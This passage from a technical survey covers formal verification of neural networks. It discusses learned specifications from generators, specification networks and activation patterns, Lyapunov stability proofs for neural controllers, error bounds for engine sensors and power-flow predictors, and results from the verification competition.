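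The CIFAR-10 experiments covered 12 kinds of change, including blur, fog, snow and compression. The average approximation error on test images was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error for pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel was off by about 0.07, or 18/255. Networks often change their labels within much smaller norm balls, so a proof for the nearest generated image may not hold for the real one.

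Their guarantees come from randomised smoothing, with the noise added to $z$, so each has a small chance of being wrong. With the strongest noise, they certified 39.4% of the test images at a radius of 3.9, the median for real changes in the latent space, and none at 10.2, the 75th percentile. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur but leaves out fog, frost and snow, so the certificates at 3.9 do not cover those kinds of weather.

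The lighting experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at every pixel. Certified accuracy at the median radius was 12.4%, compared with 30.7% on images with ordinary changes of lighting.

### Deterministic proofs over learned changes

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) replaces the smoothing with a deterministic proof. It joins the same kind of generator to a classifier and proves that the label stays correct for all $z$ with $\|z\| \le \delta$.

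The main difficulty is the generator's last layer, which has one sigmoid per output value (784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Splitting a sigmoid does not make it linear. The method first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier finds an apparent violation, the method checks whether the violation's values lie on the actual curves. Suppose the violation needs a sigmoid to return 0.7 for an input of 0, where the true value is 0.5. The method adds an upper bound made of two line segments that meet at 0.5, which excludes the false violation, and runs the verifier again. For one pair of networks, this raised the average provable $\delta$ from 0.139 to 0.157. Bound propagation alone reached 0.104.

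The table shows the number of 100 correctly classified images for which the method proved the specification within 20 minutes. The digit classifier had hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and its generator had one hidden layer of 400 neurons.

| Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
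| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These values of $\delta$ are small. The generator has eight normally distributed latent variables, and $\delta$ counts standard deviations. Even if $\delta$ limits each variable separately, all eight stay within 0.5 in fewer than one random draw in 2,000. The share of possible images covered may be larger, because some latent variables may hardly affect the image. Still, a proof for fog at $\delta = 0.5$ may cover only a few of the foggy images in the data, and the paper does not report how many.

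The proofs revealed differences that sampling missed. Two training methods gave similar accuracy on randomly sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at $\delta = 0.1$ the verifier proved the specification for 37.0% of images with one and 73.8% with the other. A third method, which used a model of the expected change during training, reached 86.6%.

Verifiers can now handle such generators with less special treatment. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to sigmoids, sines, products and other smooth operations. The method precomputes where to split each function to make the straight-line bounds on both sides as tight as possible. On a network with sine activations, it raised the share of proved cases from 4% to 60%. It is part of alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the verification competitions of 2023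 and 2024.

### Networks inside the property

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use the second network to state the property. Suppose a network $f$ drives a car and must slow down at every stop sign. A formula would have to describe every stop sign at every angle and size. They instead train a specification network $g$ to recognise stop signs and require

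$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

The same approach can limit a proof to realistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually with large errors on images unlike its training data. The specification requires the property only for images that the autoencoder reconstructs with an error below a threshold.

They extended the Marabou verifier to accept several networks at once and ran 2,200 tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The networks were tiny, with at most 105 hidden neurons, and the traffic signs were reduced to $16 \times 16$ pixels. The verifier proved the specification in 50 tasks, ran out of time on one and found counterexamples for the rest. The networks had not been trained to satisfy the specifications.

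All 50 proofs were for traffic signs and had the same form as the stop sign property. Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution made the proofs possible. Another explanation is that the specification networks rarely output "yes". If a specification network never outputs "yes", the property is true for every $f$, and the paper does not report how accurate these networks were.

The autoencoder made the counterexamples more useful. One specification required a digit classifier to be confident in its predictions. Its counterexamples looked like random noise without the autoencoder and like digits with it.

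A specification network can make two kinds of error. If it detects a stop sign where there is none, the verifier may report a harmless counterexample, which a person can recognise and dismiss. It can also miss a real stop sign, in which case the specification places no requirement on the car and no counterexample will reveal the omission. This is most dangerous when the network being verified misses the same signs. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a common standard.

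### Activation patterns

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines input sets using the hidden neurons of the network under test, because norm balls around training images are too small to contain new images. In one example, changing each pixel of a handwritten 1 by at most 0.2 changed the prediction to 8. Test images of the same digit are further away than that, so they lie outside any ball around the training image in which the prediction provably stays the same. On MNIST, such balls covered none of the test images.

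An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. In the small network from the first section, which computes $|x|$ from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the pattern "first neuron active" covers all positive inputs, however far apart they are. To find a pattern for a digit, the method measures the share of that digit's training images on which each neuron is active. It lists a neuron as active if this share is at least $\delta$ and as inactive if it is at most $1-\delta$. The verifier then tries to prove that every input that follows the pattern receives that digit's label. The pattern fixes the sign of each listed neuron's input, so the verifier doesn't need to relax that neuron's ReLU.

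The choice of $\delta$ involves a trade-off. The table adds up the paper's figures for the ten digits, using 10,000 test images.

| $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A lower $\delta$ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. Geng and colleagues report verifying patterns that covered up to 84% of the test images.

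This is far more than norm balls cover, but the proof establishes less because the pattern comes from the network itself. The proof only connects the network's hidden neurons to its output. If an unusual 7 activates the neurons typical of a 1, the proof guarantees that the network will classify it as a 1. The paper shows a test image of this kind. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives specifications from existing algorithms for the same task. Those specifications can apply to other networks, and people can compare them with what they know about the task.

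*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, removes neurons from a pattern as long as the proof still succeeds, because a shorter pattern covers more inputs. They tested this on the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, in a region where the correct advice is a weak left turn. Norm balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and the shortened pattern covered 32.43%. About two-thirds of the region was still unproven, even though the network has few inputs. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but could not verify them.

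### How far can a learned specification be trusted?

The main objection to all these methods is that the guarantee is only as good as the learned model. Wu and colleagues accept this but point out that a failed proof is still informative, because it produces a counterexample that a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. They also want people to check the generated changes regularly, much as verification teams in industry keep revising their specifications.

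Looking at counterexamples helps to find images that should not be in the input set, but it cannot find images that are missing from the set, as with the generator that never produced a dash. Finding missing images requires real images that were not used to train the model. Wong and Kolter measured coverage on such images, as did Geng and colleagues, while Katz and colleagues used training images.

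Held-out images can also give a statistical bound. Let $q$ be the share of real inputs outside the verified set. The proof rules out violations inside the set, so the probability of a violation on a random real input is at most $q$. If $n$ independent test images all lie inside the set, then with 95% confidence

$$q \le \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 images, $q$ is at most 0.1%. If a taxiing aircraft processes 100 images, and each has at most this probability of lying outside the set, the chance that at least one lies outside is at most 10%. None of these papers combines its proof with such a bound. For a generator, the calculation would also need the norm balls described earlier, because real images almost never match generated ones exactly.

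Testing the controller directly on the same 3,000 images would give the same 0.1% bound on single mistakes, without any proof. The proof is still useful because it covers every sequence of images from the set, including rare ones that a test would probably miss. It also lets developers reuse the coverage test when they retrain the controller, because coverage depends only on the generator. With or without the proof, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test data, so images from a clear day provide no bound for fog.

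Activation patterns suit this approach best, because a single run of the network shows whether an image follows a pattern. If 84% of 10,000 test images follow a verified pattern, the share among all similar images is at least 83% with 95% confidence. A system could run the same check during operation and switch to another method when an image follows no verified pattern. With a generator, the check would require searching for the nearest generated image, which takes much longer.

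A generator joined to a controller is a pipeline of networks, like those described earlier. The new version of VNN-LIB can specify the two separately, but complete verifiers still have difficulty with such problems.

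## Stability of neural controllers

Katz and colleagues proved that their taxiing aircraft stays on the runway by following every state it might reach. Control engineers more often prove that a system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, an idea Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. This function assigns a number to every state, like an energy. The number must be zero at the state where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step until the system gets there.

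Write $x$ for the current state, $f(x)$ for the next state when the controller is in charge, and $V$ for the Lyapunov function. The main condition is

$$V(f(x)) - V(x) < 0$$

for every state in some region except the resting point. This has almost the same form as the energy test for the learned pendulum model, with $V$ in place of the energy. But there the network predicted the motion, whereas here the equations of motion are known and the network is the controller inside them. The pendulum proofs also covered only small balls around test states. A moving system would soon leave such a ball, so a stability proof has to cover a whole region without gaps.

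The Lyapunov function $V$ usually can't be the physical energy. For example, a motionless pendulum has the most potential energy when it is upright, so a controller that swings it up has to add energy. Researchers therefore train a network or fit a quadratic function to serve as $V$, with its minimum at the desired resting point.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require $V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)$ for a small positive constant $\kappa$. Proving this one-step condition guarantees that, after any number of steps $t$, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its initial value.

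### Regions of attraction

Few controllers can bring a system to rest from every state. For example, a weak motor may be unable to stop a pendulum that is already falling fast. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the resting point, and a proof usually covers only some of these states.

Proving that $V$ falls everywhere in a box $B$ is not enough, because the system might leave the box while $V$ is still falling. Yang and colleagues therefore consider the set $S$ of states in $B$ where $V(x) < \rho$, for some threshold $\rho$. Their specification is that every state $x$ in $B$ satisfies

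$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ f(x) \in B\,\big].$$

If the system starts in $S$, the next state is still in $B$ and has a lower $V$, so it is in $S$ too. The same argument applies to every later step.

Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box and then took the largest set of the form $V(x) < \rho$ inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate what this loses with a system whose two coordinates both shrink by 10% per step. If $V$ is the sum of their squares and the box runs from $-1$ to 1 in each direction, the earlier approach certifies a disc of area 3.14, while theirs certifies the whole square, of area 4. The difference matters more when the box contains states that the controller cannot stabilize. When they trained a controller for a small drone under the earlier requirement, a search could always find violations.

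### A proof in one dimension

Suppose a system moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)\big).$$

Without control, the state $x$ would grow by half at every step. The controller is a two-neuron network that returns $-x$ when $x$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so the state halves at each step. Outside that range, it pushes the state towards zero with a constant force of 0.5. Starting from 0.8, the state goes to 0.7, 0.55, 0.325 and then towards zero. At 1 or $-1$ the state stays where it is, and further out it grows in magnitude without bound, so the true region of attraction is the set of states strictly between $-1$ and 1.

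Interval arithmetic on the whole range from $x = 0.4$ to $x = 0.8$ fails to prove that $V(x) = x^2$ decreases from one step to the next. The action lies between $-0.5$ and $-0.4$, so the next state is at most $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$ and its $V$ is at most 0.64. The current $V$ may be as low as 0.16, so the upper bound on the change is $0.64 - 0.16 = 0.48$, which is positive. As with the energy intervals earlier, the bound combines values from two different states, $x = 0.8$ and $x = 0.4$. Splitting the range into smaller intervals brings these two states closer together.

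| Range of $x$ | Next state, at most | Bound on the change in $V$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.48 | split |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.09 | split |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.13 | split |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.04 | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.09 | proved |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.55 | −0.06 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 | split |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.10 | proved |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.07 | proved |

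Five pieces complete the proof for this range and, by symmetry, for $-0.8$ to $-0.4$. The pieces must be narrower closer to 1, where the controller barely overcomes the growth of the state.

### Near the resting point

The same method works less well below 0.4. On a piece from $a$ to $b$, the next state is at most $1.5b - a$. This must be less than $a$, so $b$ must be less than $4a/3$. The pieces therefore shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering the range from 0.01 to 0.4 takes 13 pieces, starting from one millionth takes 45, and no finite number reaches zero. This happens because $V(f(x))$ and $V(x)$ both approach zero at the resting point, so even a slightly loose bound on their difference is positive. Monotonicity proofs have the same problem when the two inputs are equal.

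A tighter relaxation helps but does not solve the problem near zero. In this example, linear bound propagation can establish that the next state is exactly $x/2$. If the verifier then encloses each square separately, as in the pendulum proofs, five pieces are enough to get down to one millionth. But on a piece from 0 to $b$, the bound on the change in $V$ is $b^2/64$, which is positive however small $b$ is.

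One solution is to build $V$ from absolute values instead of squares. With $V(x) = |x|$, the change in $V$ is $-|x|/2$, which is linear on each side of zero, so a single split at zero makes the relaxation exact. One of the two forms of $V$ that Yang and colleagues use contains an absolute-value term, and they modified their verifier to favour splitting at the resting point.

Most researchers also exclude a small neighbourhood of the resting point from the proof. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) point out that such a proof does not establish asymptotic stability, which includes convergence to the resting point itself. The system might keep circling close to that point or, depending on the neighbourhood's shape, leave the neighbourhood again. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers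 via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) rule out such an exit by excluding a set of the form $V(x) \le c_1$. They prove that every path from a larger set $V(x) \le c_2$ enters the smaller one in finite time and never leaves it.

Linear control theory can often close the remaining gap around the resting point. A smooth system behaves almost linearly there, and small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of the linear system has a negative real part. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines this argument with a Lyapunov proof for a magnet that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. A solver proved the Lyapunov conditions over the main domain, and the largest real part of any eigenvalue close to rest was $-7.48$. The combined proof is complete only if the linear argument holds throughout the neighbourhood that the solver left out.

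### Training a controller with its Lyapunov function

A fixed controller may have no Lyapunov function that a verifier can handle, so recent methods train the two together. An earlier method, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), checked the conditions with mixed-integer programming and needed dynamics made of linear pieces. Yang and colleagues extended the approach to general nonlinear dynamics and moved the expensive proof to the end:

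1. They build the easy conditions into the networks. Subtracting the controller's output at the resting point gives the right action there, and the formula for $V$ makes it zero at rest and positive elsewhere.
2. A gradient search looks for states in the box that violate the specification and adds them to the training set.
3. Training reduces the violations at all states collected so far. It also lowers $V$ at selected states that the region of attraction should include, so that the region grows.
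4. When the search finds no more violations, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN tries to prove the specification for the whole box. Repeating this with different values of $\rho$ finds the largest region it can prove.

For the search and the training, the "or" in the specification has to become a single number. Yang and colleagues use

$$g(x) = \min\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(V(f(x)) - (1-\kappa)V(x)\big) + c\,H(f(x)),\ \ \rho - V(x)\Big),$$

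where $H$ measures how far the next state lies outside the box and $c$ is a positive weight. A state satisfies the specification exactly when $g(x) \le 0$.

The verifier bounds the controller, the equations of motion and $V$ together in one calculation. When a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box of states, as in the one-dimensional example, rather than the neurons. This is practical because the state has few dimensions.

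Yang and colleagues also proved stability for output feedback, where the controller can't observe the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from sensor readings, and the controller acts on the estimate. The estimate may be wrong, so the proof has to cover every combination of a true state and an estimation error in the box, which doubles the number of dimensions. In one example, a drone that moves in a vertical plane has to hold its height using only distances from a lidar sensor. Its state consists of its height, its tilt and their rates of change, so adding an error for each gives eight dimensions. The proof took 8.9 hours, even though the controller and the observer each had only two hidden layers of eight neurons.

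### Certified training with branch and bound

The search in step 2 makes violations rare but does not tighten the verifier's bounds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* instead trains on a proven upper bound on $g$. Certified training for image classification bounds the loss over one small ball at a time, but here the input set is the entire box, and any bound over all of it would be extremely loose. The method, CT-BaB, therefore divides the box into smaller ones and uses these as training examples. After each training pass, it halves every box it could not verify, along the direction that lowers the loss most.

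For the drone with lidar, the number of boxes grew from 44,032 to about 20 million. At the end of training, the bounds proved the specification on 94% of them without further splitting. The verifier then completed the proof by starting from these boxes and examining 2.7 billion pieces. When it started from the original box, it had not finished after 12 hours.

A trivial solution exists here too. If $V$ is at least $\rho$ almost everywhere, the certified region is almost empty and the specification holds for nearly every state, whatever the controller does. CT-BaB guards against this by lowering $V$ at random states whenever too few of them are inside the region.

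The table compares the two methods by the volume of the region each certifies. Volumes are in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row.

| System | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues: proof time | Region | CT-BaB: proof time | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 187 | 2.2 s | 458 |
| Vehicle following a path, tight steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 10.5 | 3.6 s | 14.0 |
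| Inverted pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | – | 2.7 s | 1.35 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 16 s | 47.0 |
| 2D quadrotor (drone in a vertical plane) | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | $6.7\times10^{-9}$ | 0.8 h | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ |

The region for the last system is 164 times larger by volume, but in eight dimensions, making a region 1.9 times as wide in every direction is enough to produce that increase. The larger region still fills only about 0.1% of the box, and the region for the quadrotor with full state information fills about 1%.

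The shorter proof times also exclude the additional training time. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, training on bounds took 1.5 hours, compared with 8 minutes for the earlier method, so the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. With lidar only, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours.

Verifiers have also improved. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN report that Lyapunov proofs can take less than half the time when the verifier discards parts of a box already known to be safe and uses what remains to tighten the bounds.

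### What the proof assumes

All the proofs in the table assume that the equations of motion are exact. In the one-dimensional example, $|x| < 0.8$ is a valid region if the state grows by a factor of 1.5 without control. If the true factor is 1.7, a system that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.86 and escapes. For output feedback, Yang and colleagues allow for an unknown initial state but not for continuing sensor noise.

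The equations also describe a controller that acts on the current state without delay. If the action in the example arrives one step late, the motion near zero becomes $x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t - x_{t-1}$. Starting from two values of 0.1, the state goes to 0.05, $-0.025$, $-0.088$, $-0.106$ and $-0.072$, and it keeps oscillating without settling. A proof can account for a known delay by including the previous state in the current one, but this adds dimensions.

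These proofs also approximate time. They cover a model that advances in steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, whereas real pendulums and drones move continuously. The model's equations assume that velocities or accelerations stay constant during each step.

The input set in the software must also match the one in the theorem. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code for an earlier method by Junlin Wu and others. For the vertical take-off aircraft, the proof should have covered every state in which the largest coordinate was between 0.1 and 1 in size. The code used the smallest coordinate instead, which left out every state with any coordinate below 0.1 in size, or 47% of the six-dimensional box. With the corrected code, Yang and colleagues could no longer train a controller that passed.

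### Continuous time and disturbances

Li and colleagues avoid time steps by proving the condition for continuous motion, $\nabla V(x) \cdot \dot x < 0$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state and $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$. This is harder to verify because it multiplies derivatives of $V$ by the equations of motion, and linear relaxations of products are loose. They also let the training box grow to include the paths of successful simulations. For the pole on a cart, the certified region had a volume of 306, which CT-BaB could not have reached because its box had a volume of 16.

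The proofs for two-dimensional systems took 3 to 4 seconds each, but the one for the cart took 21 hours. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, 58 hours of computing proved only that the system never leaves a certain set once inside it, not that it comes to rest. Li and colleagues had no proof for a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions and has 12 state variables, but they simulated more than a million paths, and all converged. If the starting states were an independent random sample, the system fails to converge from at most about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But longer searches could find states where $V$ did not fall, so this $V$ was not a valid Lyapunov function even though the controller seemed to work.

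Several papers from 2026 relax the assumption of an exact model. The controller for the iron ball came from recorded data. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows an unknown disturbance at every moment, as long as its size stays below a known limit, which may depend on the state. If the limit is large enough to include the model's errors, the proof covers those too, but a larger limit makes the condition harder to satisfy. The paper tested this approach on six systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* allows random disturbances and proves a minimum probability of success instead of certain success. One of its controllers has a proven probability of at least 95% of swinging a pendulum up with limited torque while avoiding high speeds and full rotations.

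### More dimensions

The number of pieces a verifier must check still grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, which *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* describes as a fundamental challenge.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by using a ReLU network for $V$, which makes $V$ linear on each of a finite number of flat-sided regions. The software lists these regions and checks them in parallel. On each region, the lowest value of $V$ is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove that $V$ is positive. The gradient of $V$ is also constant there, so the verifier has to relax only the equations of motion. This reduces the radius of the excluded neighbourhood to 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 to 0.1 for the other tools in the paper's tests.

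They proved stability for systems with up to ten dimensions. These systems model an epidemic that dies out. Each variable is the share of infected people at one node of a network. Given a valid $V$, the software checked the models with seven to ten nodes in just over 3 seconds each. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two leading tools of the 2026 competition, both reached the one-hour time limit.

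The epidemic models have no controller, however. The largest system with a neural controller was a two-jointed robot arm with four dimensions. Finding its Lyapunov function and proving the conditions took 53 minutes, and the controller was fixed in advance because the software can't yet train one. Networks can also have very many regions. One from another benchmark, with eight inputs and 512 neurons, had 6.4 million, and listing them took 16 minutes before any proof could begin.

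A large system made of many similar parts may not need a single proof over all its variables. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) studies string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one part to the next. In a line of cars, for example, a small change of speed at the front should not lead to hard braking at the back.

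## Error limits in engines and power grids, and the tools that check them

Engineers who work on engines and power grids often need a limit on how wrong a network's output can be. This is a simpler guarantee than a stability proof, which establishes where a system ends up.

### Fuel-injection sensors

An engine's control unit needs a value for the amount of fuel in each injection, but a production car has no practical way to measure it directly. A virtual sensor is a model that estimates such a quantity from signals the engine already records, which contain noise. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider et al., 2020) studies the largest error that noise within given limits could cause in the estimate.

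Write $x$ for the recorded signals, $\delta$ for the noise and $y$ for the true quantity. The specification limits the relative error:

$$\frac{|f(x+\delta) - y|}{y} \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all allowed } \delta.$$

For a test example, $y$ is a known number, so the limit on relative error consists of two linear specifications. The output must not exceed $(1+\epsilon)y$ or fall below $(1-\epsilon)y$. Proven limits on the output also give the smallest provable $\epsilon$. If the true quantity is 0.50 and the output provably stays between 0.46 and 0.57, the relative error is at most 14%.

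Without added noise, an ordinary network had a mean relative error of 6.6%. The most damaging noise found by a search raised this to 43.8%. After certified training, the mean relative error was provably at most 16.5% under any noise within the limits. The true gap between the networks' worst cases is at least this large, because 43.8% is a lower limit for the ordinary network and 16.5% is an upper limit for the certified one. Both figures are averages, so the error on a single injection could be larger.

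A limit on relative error is hardest to meet for small quantities, since an absolute error of 0.05 is 5% of 1.0 but 50% of 0.1. Wong and colleagues therefore also trained a network only for large injections, between 0.6 and 1.0 on a normalised scale. Its error was 3% without added noise and provably at most 10.69% with it.

Unlike several specifications in earlier sections, this one has no trivial solution. A network that ignores its input is unaffected by noise, but the specification compares the output with the true quantity, so a constant output fails it for most examples.

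### Power-flow equations

Grid operators regularly decide how much each power station should generate. AC optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest settings that meet demand without overloading any equipment. Solving it exactly takes time, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the demand. These predictions are not guaranteed to obey the laws of electricity.

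A bus is a point in the grid where lines, generators or consumers connect. Each bus $i$ has a voltage of size $V_i$ and phase angle $\theta_i$. Let $p_i^g$ be the real power generated there and $p_i^d$ the real power demanded, and let $q_i^g$ and $q_i^d$ be the same for reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing any net work. The balance equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
p_i^g - p_i^d &= V_i \sum_k V_k \big( G_{ik}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_k) + B_{ik}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_k) \big),\\
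q_i^g - q_i^d &= V_i \sum_k V_k \big( G_{ik}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_k) - B_{ik}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_k) \big),
\end{aligned}$$

where the constants $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ describe the lines. The left-hand side is the power that the bus has left over, and the right-hand side is the power that the lines carry away at these voltages.

A real grid always satisfies the power balance equations, so a prediction that violates them describes a state that cannot occur. If operators used the predicted settings, the actual voltages, flows or generator outputs would differ from the plan. A large shortage of generation slows the generators and lowers the frequency of the whole grid, and operators may have to disconnect customers.

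Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory created the power-flow benchmark in the annual verification competition, which covers this balance and three other constraints. Violating the other three has more direct consequences: an overloaded line can overheat, a generator cannot produce more than its maximum, and a voltage outside its limits can damage equipment.

### Adding the equations to the network

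The competition's original specification language had no sines or cosines. Kaulen and colleagues describe how the benchmark avoids this problem by making the equations part of the network. The first part uses only weighted sums and ReLUs to predict the settings from the demand. The second part takes the settings and the demand, evaluates the equations, and returns the size of each violation. For a verifier, the two parts are a single computation graph $h$ with the demand $x$ as its input, and the specification is linear in the outputs:

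$$h_j(x) \le \tau_j \quad \text{for every constraint } j.$$

The pendulum energy test kept its formula in the specification and relaxed it separately. Here the verifier relaxes each sine, product and square like any other nonlinear operation in a network.

Demand is both an input to the network and a term in the shortage calculation, and the proof may depend on that connection. Suppose a single line without resistance supplies a town. With both voltages at 1 and a line constant of 10, the line delivers $10\sin\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in voltage angle between its ends. The network predicts $\Delta = 0.1\,d$ for demand $d$ between 0 and 5. The shortage is then $d - 10\sin(0.1\,d)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.206 at $d=5$, or about 21 megawatts if one unit is 100 megawatts, as is common.

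Interval arithmetic bounds demand and delivery separately. Demand may be 5 and delivery may be 0, so it allows a shortage of 5. The chord of the sine between 0 and 0.5 gives $\sin\Delta \ge 0.9589\,\Delta$, and therefore

$$d - 10\sin(0.1\,d) \le d - 0.9589\,d = 0.0411\,d \le 0.206.$$

This bound is exact because $d$ stays in the formula until the end. In a full grid, each balance equation sums many products of two voltages and a sine or cosine, and their errors accumulate, so a verifier has to split the problem.

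### Choosing where to split

Splitting a ReLU's input range is easy because zero is the only sensible place to do it, but a sine or an exponential has no such point. GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' extension of branch and bound, therefore chooses both which neuron to split and where to split its range.

They choose the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines enclosing the curve on each side. For example, suppose the function is the exponential on $[0,4]$, and each piece has its chord as the upper line and the tangent at its midpoint as the lower line. The area is 81.6 without a split, 24.8 with a split in the middle, at 2, and 18.9 with a split at 2.6. The better point is further right because the curve bends more there.

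Doing this calculation at every split would take too long, so GenBaB computes the best points in advance for a grid of possible lower and upper limits, stores them in a table, and looks up the nearest entry during the proof. The table is filled once per model, which took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes in the tests. When a value feeds several nonlinear functions, GenBaB adds up their areas, because a split that is ideal for one function may be poor for another. In a power-flow graph, for example, the same difference in angle feeds both a sine and a cosine.

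Choosing which neuron to split is harder, because the verifier would ideally try every possible split and recompute the final bound each time. GenBaB estimates the new bound instead. Its first pass through the network stores two linear functions of the input for each neuron, one below the neuron's value and one above it. A split changes only the relaxation of the functions that immediately follow the neuron, so GenBaB updates those relaxations and inserts the stored linear functions, without going back through all the earlier layers. An older rule for ReLU networks ignored some of the linear terms that GenBaB keeps.

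The table shows how much each choice contributed for CIFAR-10 classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons, at a radius of 1/255. Each figure is the number of proofs for 100 images, after removing images that were too easy or had a known counterexample.

| Activation function | No splitting | Older rule, split in the middle | New choice of neuron | New choice of neuron and point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
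| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

For the first three functions, almost all of the improvement over the older rule came from choosing the neuron. The precomputed points mattered mainly for GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

On the power-flow benchmark, which then had 23 tasks, a search found a counterexample for one and GenBaB proved the other 22. The same verifier proved 16 without any splitting. When it split only the ReLUs, it proved 18 using an existing rule to choose which neuron to split, and 21 using GenBaB's rule. Splitting the sines, products and other smooth functions added only one more proof, probably because the part of the graph that makes the predictions consists entirely of ReLUs. Splitting smooth functions is much more important for networks without ReLUs.

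These proofs also cover less than a grid operator would want. They apply only to demands close to one for which a good solution is known, and Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws. The benchmark's creators adjusted both the size of the changes and the permitted violation $\tau$ according to whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample, so the limits are based on the networks' performance rather than the grid's requirements. A proof for practical use would use the operator's limits and cover the full range of expected demand.

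### How many problems the tools can solve

The verification competition gives all tools the same problems and similarly priced hardware, and sets a time limit for each problem. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools on 3,618 problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

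Many of the problems concern ordinary robustness. The table lists the main groups that go beyond it and the number of problems each tool solved. The problems in some groups changed between the two years.

| Subject | Problems | Alpha-beta-CROWN, 2025 | Alpha-beta-CROWN, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Learned database indexes and video streaming | 194 | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 |
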